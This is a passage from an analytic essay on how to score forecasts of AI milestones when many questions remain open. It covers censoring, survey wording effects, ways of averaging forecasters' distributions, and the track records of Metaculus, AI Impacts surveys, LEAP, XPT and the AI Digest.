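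Full distributions over dates remove the need to guess, because analysts can treat every question as if its deadline were the cut-off date. For an open question, the censored logarithmic score then equals the ordinary logarithmic score for a "no" on that date. Forecasts for several dates, such as LEAP's, only partly remove the need to guess, because an analyst whose cut-off falls between two of the dates has to interpolate.

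Informative withdrawals remain a problem even with modelling. In simulations by Lillelund and colleagues, as censoring became more dependent on the event times, standard scores moved further from their true values and could improve even as the predictions got worse. A filter that keeps only the questions that survived to their deadlines has the same weakness.

Analysts can also use each remedy to check the other. If the model estimates that milestones arrive 40% faster than forecast, but forecasts on the questions past their deadlines are well calibrated, then either the long-range forecasts really do place milestones too late or the analyst has assumed the wrong shape for the forecast distributions. Rerunning the model on the questions with full distributions would help tell which.

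## Surveys and forecasting platforms: what the stated dates measure

The best remedies for surprisingly-early bias require a forecast probability for every date up to the cut-off, but forecasters rarely give probabilities for every date. Most surveys collect three numbers, and an analyst then fits a curve to them. A published "expert date" therefore depends on the question wording, the type of curve and the averaging method, as well as on what the experts believe.

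### A year or "never"

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning a machine able to match or beat an ordinary person at the majority of jobs. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of this. They could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". The median years across the 170 responses were 2022, 2040 and 2075, respectively.

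Two respondents ticked "never" for the 10% probability, seven for 50% and 28 for 90%. The survey's medians and means exclude these answers. A "never" for 90% means that the respondent sees more than a 10% chance that the machine will never exist, though the same person might think it has even odds of existing by 2040. The answer gives information about the level at which the person's survival curve flattens out, which a cure model estimates.

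Leaving out the 28 "never" answers for the 90% probability makes the median earlier. If the other 142 respondents all gave a year, 2075 is their median. Counting every "never" as later than any stated year would move the median to about the 60th percentile of the stated years. For the 50% probability, the same change would move it only to about the 52nd percentile. The mean cannot include "never" answers, and it is a poor summary even without them. For the 90% probability it was 2183, more than a century after the median, because some respondents named years in the distant future.

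Respondents may not have used the "never" box consistently. Only 1.2% ticked it when asked when there would be a 10% chance of such a machine existing, but in another question almost 18% chose the option that no method would ever contribute to one.

### Three answers and a fitted curve

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, nearly four times as many as in 2022 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues) still described the 2023 survey, whose forecasts are now three years old, as the most recent large-scale expert survey.

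Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a two-parameter family of curves for waiting times, to each person's three pairs, then averaged the probabilities across people for each date. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the average probability in the 2023 survey was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, 13 years later than in the 2023 survey.

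A gamma distribution always reaches 100% eventually, so the fitted curve rules out "never" even if the respondent does not. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) point this out in *Forecasting AI Progress* about their own 2019 survey, which used the same curves. In an invented example, a respondent gives a milestone a 60% chance of ever happening and, if it does happen, a constant hazard with a median of ten years. The respondent would then answer 30% within 10 years, 45% within 20 and 58% within 50. The gamma curve that best fits these answers by least squares matches all three to within about four percentage points, but it gives the milestone an 87% chance of happening within 200 years, compared with the respondent's 60%.

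The fitted gamma distribution introduces little error over the next few decades, where the answers constrain it, so it is fairly safe to use for calculating expected events by 2030. The year in which it gives a 90% chance depends mostly on the choice of a gamma distribution rather than on the researchers' answers.

### How wording moves the date

Half of the AI Impacts respondents got a fixed-year version of the questions, which usually asked for the probability of the milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half got a fixed-probability version, which asked for the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The two versions should describe the same beliefs, but in 2023 the 50% date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 with fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues found that fixed probabilities gave earlier dates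 in all three surveys. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues estimated that fixed probabilities made timelines 57% shorter.

AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the wording must have caused most of the gap. Neither version is known to measure belief better. If the hazard is constant, a median of 17 years implies 0.041 expected events a year and a median of 34 years implies 0.020. Comparing the same outcomes with each set of answers would therefore give observed-to-expected ratios that differ by a factor of two.

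Describing the event differently has an even larger effect. The 50% date was 2047 for respondents asked when machines could do all *tasks* and 2116 for those asked when machines could do all *occupations*. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two events should come close together. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but they note that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". The question about occupations also came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

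Only the question about tasks includes the assumption about disruption, so if AI development halts, an analyst should end observation at that point for that question but not for the one about occupations.

The survey's 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a payment website, raise a separate difficulty. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory chose to. When a laboratory demonstrates such a task after eight months of work, the milestone as defined was reached at least eight months earlier. If no laboratory has tried, the task may already be feasible while its question still looks open. It would then be wrong to treat the question as right-censored, which requires knowing that the event has not happened. An analyst can avoid this by using public demonstration as the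 milestone instead, but demonstration comes later than the feasibility respondents forecast, so their forecasts would look too early.

### Respondents as subjects

A Cox model that uses stated years as event times measures opinion, just as a Kaplan-Meier curve does. Suppose an analyst gives each respondent to the 2023 survey one row, with the year in which that person's fitted curve reaches 50% as the event time and the wording of the question as a covariate. If the individual dates are roughly exponentially distributed, with a median of 17 years under the fixed-probability wording and 34 years under the other, the estimated hazard ratio for the fixed-probability wording will be about 2. This ratio describes how the stated dates differ between the two wordings, and it would be a mistake to read it as a difference in how fast machines will overtake humans.

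The number is instead a sound estimate of how wording changes stated dates. Zhang and colleagues used a similar model for that purpose, a regression on the logarithm of each person's 50% date. They also found that researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those with degrees from North America. This is a difference between researchers, since all of them are forecasting the same event, which will have one date.

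The confidence band around the average forecast narrowed between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample, not to greater agreement among researchers.

Stated years can also change, unlike recorded event times such as a patient's date of death. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 survey and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. The group's combined 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076 in a little over three years, though the change was not statistically significant in such a small sample.

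Treating "never" as a censored answer contradicts what the respondent said. Censoring is meant for cases where an event time exists but the study did not observe it, as with a patient who leaves a trial early, whereas "never" is a complete answer. If the analyst censors the respondent at the survey date, the Kaplan-Meier estimator assumes that they would have named years in the same proportions as everyone else, which has the same effect as deleting the answer. Censoring at 2100 assumes that they would have named a year after 2100, in the same proportions as the others who did.

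Censoring the "never" answers at a date later than every stated year avoids the problem. The curve then levels off at the share of respondents who answered "never", and its median accounts for them correctly. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 4.1% of respondents thought the probability of the machine existing would never reach 50%, but this does not mean that experts gave a 4.1% chance that it would never exist.

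### Averaging distributions in hazard terms

Combining forecasters properly means combining their curves. Suppose forecaster i has weight wᵢ, survival function Sᵢ and hazard hᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. Averaging the probabilities at each date, as the AI Impacts surveys do, gives

S(t) = Σ wᵢSᵢ(t)

The hazard of this pooled curve is

h(t) = Σ wᵢSᵢ(t)hᵢ(t) / Σ wᵢSᵢ(t)

The pooled hazard at time t is an average of the individual hazards, with each forecaster's weight multiplied by the probability they gave that the milestone would not have been reached by t. The longer the question stays open, the less weight goes to forecasters who expected an early arrival.

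If two equally weighted forecasters have constant hazards of 0.5 and 0.05 a year, the pooled hazard starts at their average, 0.275. After five years, the first forecaster's survival probability is exp(−2.5) = 0.082 and the second's is exp(−0.25) = 0.779. The first forecaster's share of the weight has fallen from 50% to 0.082/(0.082 + 0.779), or 9.5%. The pooled hazard is then 0.095 × 0.5 + 0.905 × 0.05 = 0.093, about a third of its starting value, although neither forecaster's hazard has changed.

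Averaging the hazards gives a different curve, because the pooled hazard stays at 0.275 however long the milestone remains open. Another option is to average the quantiles, which puts every pooled percentile, including the median, halfway between the corresponding percentiles of the two forecasts.

| What the analyst averages | Hazard at the start | Hazard after 5 years | Chance of still being open at 5 years | Cumulative hazard at 5 years | Median |
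|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.275 | 0.093 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 3.6 years |
| Hazards | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 2.5 years |
| Quantiles | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 7.6 years |

If the question is still open after five years, the same two forecasts contribute 0.45, 0.84 or 1.38 expected events, depending on the method of averaging. This choice can therefore change the observed-to-expected ratio by a factor of three, as much as many real forecasting errors do.

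Averaging probabilities is right if one of the two forecasters is correct and nobody knows which. The weights then follow Bayes' rule, which multiplies each forecaster's credibility by the probability that forecaster gave to what has happened so far. An arrival would shift weight toward the faster forecaster, who would have ended with 86% of it if the milestone had come after exactly one year. Averaging hazards doesn't update the weights, so a forecaster who expected an early arrival keeps the same weight after five years without one.

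The new weights apply to the question that produced them, and using them for other questions assumes that a forecaster who expected one milestone too early also expects the rest too early. Multiplying the evidence across questions also produces overconfident weights if the milestones depend on each other. If each of the two forecasters gave the same forecast for three milestones, and all three were still open after five years, the multiplication would leave the one who expected them earlier with 0.1% of the weight. If one chip shortage had delayed all three, the calculation would be counting much of the same evidence three times.

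Yu, Taylor and Meng note in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* that averaging probabilities can make the pooled distribution too wide, and that averaging quantiles gives a narrower one. In the example, both methods give a mean of 11 years, but the standard deviation is 16.8 years with probabilities and 11 with quantiles. Averaging quantiles may be better when forecasters mostly agree about how AI works and differ because their judgements are noisy. But some people expect AI progress to accelerate rapidly and others expect a plateau, so disagreement about AI milestones looks more like competing theories, which favours averaging probabilities.

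Zhang and colleagues also combined their 2019 answers by taking the median of each gamma parameter across respondents. With the two forecasters here, this happens to give the same curve as averaging the quantiles. On the survey data, it gave a steeper curve than averaging the probabilities did, though the 50% date stayed close to 2060. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) studies methods that average the probabilities and then reshape the result to correct its spread. Choosing how much to reshape takes a good number of resolved questions, which a set of AI milestones lacks.

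### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2026

The main source of newer expert forecasts is LEAP, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying the panel's 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Because the panel is the same from wave to wave, a change in the average is less likely to come from a change in who answered.

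In LEAP's numerical forecasts, differences between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. For the two forecasters in the example, the split is 29% and 71%, because the slower forecaster is very unsure of the date.

The spring 2026 question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) had separate parts for whether AGI would arrive and when, so it needs no "never" box. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and experts gave the same median probability that it would arrive, 80%. The year they gave, conditional on arrival, was slightly earlier for superforecasters (2047) than for experts (2050). Multiplying the probability that AGI ever arrives by the conditional probability that it arrives by each date, as in the earlier example, gives a curve that levels off below 100%.

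The event in this LEAP question occurs when more than half of the panelists think a system meets LEAP's definition. The system must be commercially available and outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If the panel's membership changed, the date could move without any change in AI.

Another LEAP question asked what share of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that a "rapid progress" scenario best matches reality. The average answer was 23%, which the first version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported as a 23% chance of that scenario. But someone who is certain that the panel will split 23 to 77 gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that every panelist will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that none will. Only the second person's answer is a probability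 an analyst could place on a survival curve.

Forecasts in a wave can also go out of date while the survey is still open. In spring 2026, LEAP also asked what METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks would be by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes three days before the survey closed. Someone who gave an answer near the medians in April was predicting that the time horizon would double in eight months, but someone who gave the same answer on 10 May may have been predicting hardly any further progress. An analyst should therefore date each answer, because a single date for the wave would treat some people's knowledge of the result as foresight.

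Other waves have added more questions about dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that an earlier wave asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the institute had announced that AI agents were probably on a par with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, meaning that their scores were statistically indistinguishable. Whether that milestone has arrived therefore depends on whether the question's exact wording requires AI to beat human forecasters or only to match them.

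### Forecasters who prefer early rewards

On a forecasting platform, scores give people a reason to be accurate, but their timing can also give people a reason to name dates they do not believe. In *Time preference effects in forecasting* (July 2026), Yannick Hoga and Niklas Lehmann study forecasters who receive their score as soon as the event happens, or at a final deadline if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster values rewards less the later they come, at a rate r a year. Let F(t) be the forecaster's true probability that the event happens by time t. Under the CRPS, the report that gives the best expected discounted score is

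G(t) = F(t) · E[exp(−rT) | T ≤ t] / E[exp(−rT)]

where T is the time of the event or the deadline, whichever comes first. G(t) is never below F(t), so the best report always puts the event earlier than the forecaster believes. The reason is that an early event brings an early score, which matters more to the forecaster, so it pays to be most accurate in the cases where the event comes soon.

For an event with a constant hazard λ and a very distant deadline, the formula implies that the best report is a constant hazard of λ + r. Someone who believes the median is 16 years and discounts at r = 5% a year would report a median of 7.4 years.

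To look for this effect, Hoga and Lehmann compared 775 yes-or-no Metaculus questions about scheduled events, such as elections, with 798 about events that could happen on any day before a deadline. When forecasters said 25%, scheduled events happened 23.2% of the time and unscheduled ones 17.1%. Surprisingly-early bias cannot explain these results, because Hoga and Lehmann excluded questions whose deadlines had not yet passed.

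The gap persisted in a comparison of each of 202 active forecasters' answers about scheduled and unscheduled events, with the questions weighted to balance their topics. For events that happened 30% of the time, the typical forecast was 32.9% if the event was scheduled and 36.4% if it was not. Systematic error added 0.0023 to the Brier score on scheduled events and about 0.011 on unscheduled ones. The difference is at least 3.5% of the forecasters' total Brier score on unscheduled events if they did no worse than always answering 50%, which would score 0.25.

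The data show convincingly that forecasts of unscheduled events were too high, but they are weaker evidence that impatience was the cause. In the version of the theory for yes-or-no questions, discounting multiplies the odds a forecaster reports by the value of an early "yes" relative to a "no" at the deadline. Going from 32.9% to 36.4% multiplies the odds by 1.17, so an early "yes" would have to be worth 17% more. Half the forecasts had a horizon of less than 118 days, and at 5% a year a wait of that length reduces a reward's value by less than 2%. For discounting to explain the gap, forecasters would have to be far more impatient for points than investors are for money.

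A general tendency to expect too much change would produce the same pattern. Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of preferences from a mental bias tied to unscheduled events. As evidence for impatience, they cite 197 questions that could resolve early only as "no". Forecasts on these questions tended to be too low, as the theory predicts, but this pattern was less clear, and most of the questions were about competitions such as the Super Bowl.

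It is also uncertain how far the result applies to AI. Only 3% of the forecasts on unscheduled events were about AI, and most were short-range. Hoga and Lehmann expect a larger distortion in long-range forecasts, where there is more waiting to discount. But other errors can outweigh this distortion. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress. If impatience made any of those forecasts earlier, the forecasters' actual beliefs were even further off.

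### Using distorted forecasts as covariates

Suppose the medians in the five-question example (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years) are what the forecasters believe, with constant hazards, and that they discount at 5% a year and face no deadline. They would report medians of 0.9, 1.7, 3.1, 5.1 and 7.4 years. This distortion preserves the order, but it shrinks the longest forecast by more than half and hardly changes the shortest.

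The Cox model uses the distances between forecasts as well as their order. With the reported medians, the estimated hazard ratio per doubling falls from 0.47 to 0.39, because the same differences in arrival are spread over fewer doublings. Forecasts would appear to separate fast and slow milestones more sharply than the underlying beliefs do. This shift is much smaller than the uncertainty in an estimate based on only three events, but a larger dataset would not remove it.

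Overstated hazards affect the observed-to-expected ratio more directly. Each reported hazard is too high by 0.05 a year, and the questions were under observation for 14.5 years in total, so the expected count rises by 0.73, from 3.03 to 3.76. The ratio drops from 0.99 to 0.80. An analyst would conclude that the forecasters expected milestones too soon, when their beliefs were about right. The ratio still correctly evaluates the forecasts as reported, which is what readers need if they plan to rely on similar forecasts.

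A bias that varies between questions can also change the order of the forecasts. Suppose the platform scores one question when its milestone arrives and another only on a fixed date. A forecaster who believes the medians are 8 and 6 years would report 5.1 and 6, reversing the order. Survey wording can do the same. AI Impacts' forecasts were 24 years from the survey for all tasks and 93 for all occupations, even though the two events are nearly the same. A model in which each doubling of the median halves the hazard would give the first event about four times the hazard of the second.

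Analysts can deal with wording by including it as a covariate or by using only one version of each question. Impatience is harder to correct afterwards because nobody knows each forecaster's discount rate, and almost all AI milestones are unscheduled, so there are few scheduled ones for comparison. Hoga and Lehmann prefer to prevent the problem by asking whether the event will have happened by a fixed date and releasing the score only on that date, even if the answer is known earlier. LEAP's questions about 2027, 2030 and 2040 already have suitable dates. However, a forecaster who is right about a proof in 2026 would have to wait until 2040 for part of the score, which gives them little incentive to work hard on the forecast now.

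## Track records of AI question sets with many open questions

Several sets of AI forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened, and people have scored some of them. Many questions were usually still open at the time, so the forecasters' scores depend partly on how the scorer treated those questions.

### Metaculus in 2021

In 2021 Metaculus had 259 questions about AI, 41 of them about when something would happen. Seven of the 41 had resolved. Six of those seven events came before the forecast median, and five came before the lower quartile. Judging by these seven, AI was moving much faster than forecasters had expected.

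However, most of the 41 questions had long horizons, so the first to resolve were likely to be those whose events came early. This is called surprisingly-early bias, and counting the 34 open questions as well removes it. The quartiles of each forecast show roughly how likely forecasters thought the event was to happen by 2021. The table uses the forecasts in place a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answers became obvious.

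| Forecast probability of the event by 2021 | Questions | Expected events | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |
| Total | 41 | 5.75 to 16 | 7 |

The ends of each range are the number of questions multiplied by the lowest and highest probabilities in the band. Seven events occurred, against 5.75 to 16 expected, so the observed-to-expected ratio is between 0.44 and 1.22. Progress may have been slightly faster than forecast or less than half as fast, and the result no longer looks like a large surprise. The upper limit of 1.22 assumes that forecasters gave a 0% probability to all 30 questions in the lowest band, which favors the view that progress was fast. If those forecasts averaged 5% and the others were in the middle of their bands, the expected count would be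 8.6 and the ratio 0.81.

The 11 questions with forecasts of at least 25% are more informative, because their bands put tighter limits on the expected number of events. Forecasters expected between 5.75 and 8.5 of these events to happen, and four did.

Late resolution could change the conclusion again. Commenters thought that one of the three open questions in the top band should already have resolved, which would raise the band's count from four events to five. The person who wrote many of the site's AI questions planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks, but had not done so 18 months later. Those 40 may have included few date questions. But two more events among the 11 likeliest questions would bring their count to six, within the expected range. Nine more anywhere in the set would bring the total to 16, the most that the forecasts could have implied.

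Another 41 questions on the platform give a cleaner test. Each asked whether some development would happen by a given date less than a year away, and all have resolved. The median forecasts implied 17.5 developments, and 11 happened. If those forecasts were right and the questions were independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would be 2.5%. Using the lower quartile of the forecasters' answers instead of the median raises that chance to 25%. Omitting open questions cannot explain the shortfall, because omitting them makes progress look too fast.

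When predicting quantities, such as the number of papers on a topic, forecasters were instead far too sure of their numbers. Of 16 resolved questions, only two had outcomes between the forecast quartiles, where about eight should have been. There was no sign of a shared error about pace, since eight outcomes were on the side of faster or less safe AI development and eight were on the other side.

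Some developments also failed to happen for reasons that had little to do with AI capabilities. In one case, nobody seems to have tried to improve on the existing result. In another, a system met the question's technical requirement, but nobody submitted the work to a journal, which was also required.

### The 2016 expert survey after six and a half years

Levermore (2023) scored forecasts for 32 narrow tasks from AI Impacts' 2016 survey, in which researchers gave the years by which each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant achievable within a year, so Levermore counted a task as feasible by February 2022, 5.5 years after the survey, if somebody had publicly done it by February 2023.

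This method uses the same date for every task and counts the tasks not yet reached, so it cannot be biased toward tasks reached surprisingly early. Levermore estimated that the researchers had expected about nine tasks to be feasible by that date, and judged that ten were (90% range 7 to 15). Linear interpolation between the published median years gives 9.2 expected tasks, which supports the estimate of nine. The researchers seem to have judged the pace about right.

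The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where answering 50% to everything would give 0.25. To calculate it, Levermore rounded each forecast down to 50% or 10%, and rounded anything below 10% up to 10%. The score was 0.19 until critics persuaded Levermore to change two judgments. Levermore reclassified beating the best StarCraft players as not reached and explaining a computer's moves in a game as reached, so the number of tasks reached stayed at ten. The whole increase came from the second task, which had a forecast of 10%, because the StarCraft forecast was 50% and scores the same whether or not the task was reached.

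Other tasks were just as open to dispute. In StarCraft, DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of players but not the very best, though it might have beaten anyone if DeepMind hadn't limited how fast it could act. One coding task was to write a sorting program from a specification and some examples. Language models could do this, but they had trained on public code containing such programs, and critics disagreed about whether that broke the rules. Writing a high-school essay that earned high marks was another close call, and counting it as reached would have raised the Brier score to 0.24. Changing any task with a 10% forecast from "not reached" to "reached" adds 0.025 to the score. Two such changes would make the experts' score worse than answering 50% every time.

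Levermore also tested whether the forecasts would have scored better if they had all been earlier or later. This test is an informal version of the accelerated failure time model.

| Change to every forecast time | Levermore's Brier score | Tasks expected by 5.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.27 | 4.9 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 | |
| None | 0.21 | 9.2 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 | |
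| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 | about 15 |

The original forecasts did best, but the margin is less secure than it looks. Applying the rounding rule consistently to the published table gives 0.24 for the longer times and 0.25 for the shorter ones, instead of 0.27 and 0.29. The last column's expected counts, calculated with the straight-line method, test pace more directly. A count of ten tasks reached fits a pace about 6% faster than forecast. But Levermore's range of 7 to 15 fits anything from about 15% slower to 50% faster, before allowing for chance. Disagreement about which tasks AI had mastered therefore limits the result as much as the small number of tasks does.

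The good overall fit also hides two errors that cancel.

| Forecast median | Tasks | Expected by 5.5 years | Judged reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 7 years | 11 | 6.2 | 4 |
| 8 to 10 years | 17 | 2.7 | 6 |
| 20 to 50 years | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |

Tasks that researchers thought were close took longer than forecast, and those they thought were about ten years away came sooner. One explanation is that the researchers exaggerated the differences between easy and hard tasks. Another, from Levermore, is that AI advanced faster than expected in text and coding and more slowly in games and robotics. Five of the six early arrivals in the middle row involved language or code, while the missing tasks in the top row included StarCraft, Atari games and folding laundry. Both explanations fit, and 32 tasks are too few to tell them apart. The researchers had given a 90% chance that AI would beat the best players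 at Angry Birds within six years. It had not, and Levermore thinks the main reason is that no laboratory seriously tried.

To check whether the researchers knew which tasks would come first, Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once and got a worse score of 0.31. But with the same rounding rule, the average over all possible shuffles is 0.27. About one in nine shuffles scores at least as well as the real forecasts, so there is only weak evidence that the researchers were skilled at ranking the tasks.

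These results all come from the fixed-probability version of the questions, and the fixed-year version often produced later forecasts. For example, respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of an AI song in the top forty gave a median of ten years, but those asked for the chance within ten years gave a median of only 27.5%. Progress would probably look faster than expected if it were compared with the fixed-year answers.

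### When a milestone can only be early

Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored the same survey differently, comparing the year AI reached each milestone with the researchers' median forecast. Six milestones came earlier than forecast and six came later, and Alexander concluded that the experts had judged the overall pace "just right".

This method treats the milestones unequally. Alexander was writing in 2023, when a milestone with a median in 2026 could be early or undecided but not late. All six early milestones had medians in 2026. The fair comparison uses only the 11 milestones whose median years had come. None arrived before its median year, two arrived in it, three arrived up to a year later, and six had not arrived. The researchers had been too optimistic about these milestones, which agrees with the top row of the last table.

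The same problem is worse in Alexander's scoring of the 2022 survey, which repeated the questions with new respondents. Every median forecast in that survey was 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late in 2023. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening by the time they did.

Three of the nine also don't belong in the count, because AI had reached them before the survey began. One was winning at poker, which an AI called Pluribus had done in 2019, but the respondents' median was 2027. This is strong evidence that they did not know the state of the field, but it is not a forecasting error in the usual sense.

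That leaves 29 milestones, of which six arrived within about a year. If each had a constant hazard that matched its 2022 median, the expected number of arrivals in the first year would be 3.8. The ratio of actual to expected arrivals is 1.6, so progress still looks faster than forecast, but by far less than nine to nil suggests. The ratio would be higher if respondents meant a hazard that starts low and rises.

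Timing and dependence weaken the evidence further. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and reached five of the six milestones by itself. Only about one was expected by then, so an analyst who ended the observation period at that point would have found a ratio of observed to expected milestones above 5. Because a single product reached all five, they are also much closer to one independent observation than to five.

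Even Alexander's two tables are inconsistent with each other. The table for the 2016 survey lists transcribing speech and constructing a new view of a filmed scene as reached, but the table for 2022 lists both as still open.

Alexander also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to become able to do the tasks and the actual order. If that is typical, a Cox model would give a hazard ratio close to 1 per doubling of the forecast, and the forecasts would be of little use for ranking milestones.

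### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasts of a benchmark score on a fixed date avoid these problems, because every question resolves on the same day whether progress is fast or slow. An early series covered MATH, a set of contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the scores after one year were in the far upper tail of the forecasters' predictions.

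A larger test came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results.

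| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Unlike the other three, the Olympiad question asked for the year in which an AI would win gold. It was included in the 2025 scoring because an AI had won. Otherwise, the question would have stayed open and the average would have covered only the benchmarks. Another question, which asked when the first advanced AI would become publicly known, was left for a later round because it had no answer yet.

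A low probability for an event that happened is hard to interpret without considering similar events that did not happen. Suppose the tournament had included ten independent date questions, each with the superforecasters' 2.3% chance of the event happening by July 2025. The chance of at least one event by then would be 21%, or 59% with the experts' 8.6%. The proper check is to add up the probabilities of an event by mid-2025 across all date questions, including the open ones, and compare the sum with the number of events that happened.

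Without the Olympiad, the averages are 12% for the superforecasters and 30% for the experts, so the finding that they underestimated AI doesn't come from the treatment of open questions. But the finding rests on three benchmarks, and the same few language models drove the scores on all of them, so the three results are close to one piece of evidence.

Participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

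The 134 questions left out include most of the long-range ones. Those due in 2030 cover US spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who work or look for work, and software's share of the US economy. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If progress on benchmarks was faster than people expected but economic change was not, the answers to these questions could reverse the result.

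The tournament also provides little basis for choosing whose long-range forecasts to trust. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions, and accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The data therefore do not support using these first scores to weight forecasts for 2050.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

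In a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
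| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

All of these questions had the same fixed date, so no open questions affect the result. Forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their largest error was on revenue. The $4.7 billion starting figure was partly out of date, as the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but Epoch AI estimates that this explains only a small part of the error. The rate then grew almost fivefold in a year.

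The respondents were unusual because half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, while many other forecasters were more cautious about AI. The survey therefore shows that people with very short timelines were about right on benchmarks for one year.

The almost perfect FrontierMath median also came partly from luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, and it scored about 24%, up from the previous best of 2%. The median before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median after it was about 10% above. The combined median was 40% because these errors nearly cancelled.

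Respondents could also give 80% intervals, and these were well calibrated for the benchmarks. Between 70% and 87% of the intervals contained the true value, depending on the benchmark, compared with only 58% for revenue.

Survey respondents estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own rating of its models' danger in four areas. OpenAI raised three of the ratings. Respondents had put the chance of an increase at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The forecast for the fourth area, persuasion, was 40%, but OpenAI abolished that category in April 2025, so the question had no answer and the organisers dropped it.

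The missing answer matters little, because the ratio of observed to expected increases is above 1 whether it is left out or included. Leaving it out gives three increases against 1.55 expected, a ratio of 1.9. Including it raises the expected count to 1.95 and gives a ratio of 1.5 if the rating would have stayed the same, or 2.1 if it would have gone up. With so few questions, though, the result could be chance. Three increases out of three would happen about 12% of the time if the forecasts were correct and independent.

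### Pace relative to AI 2027

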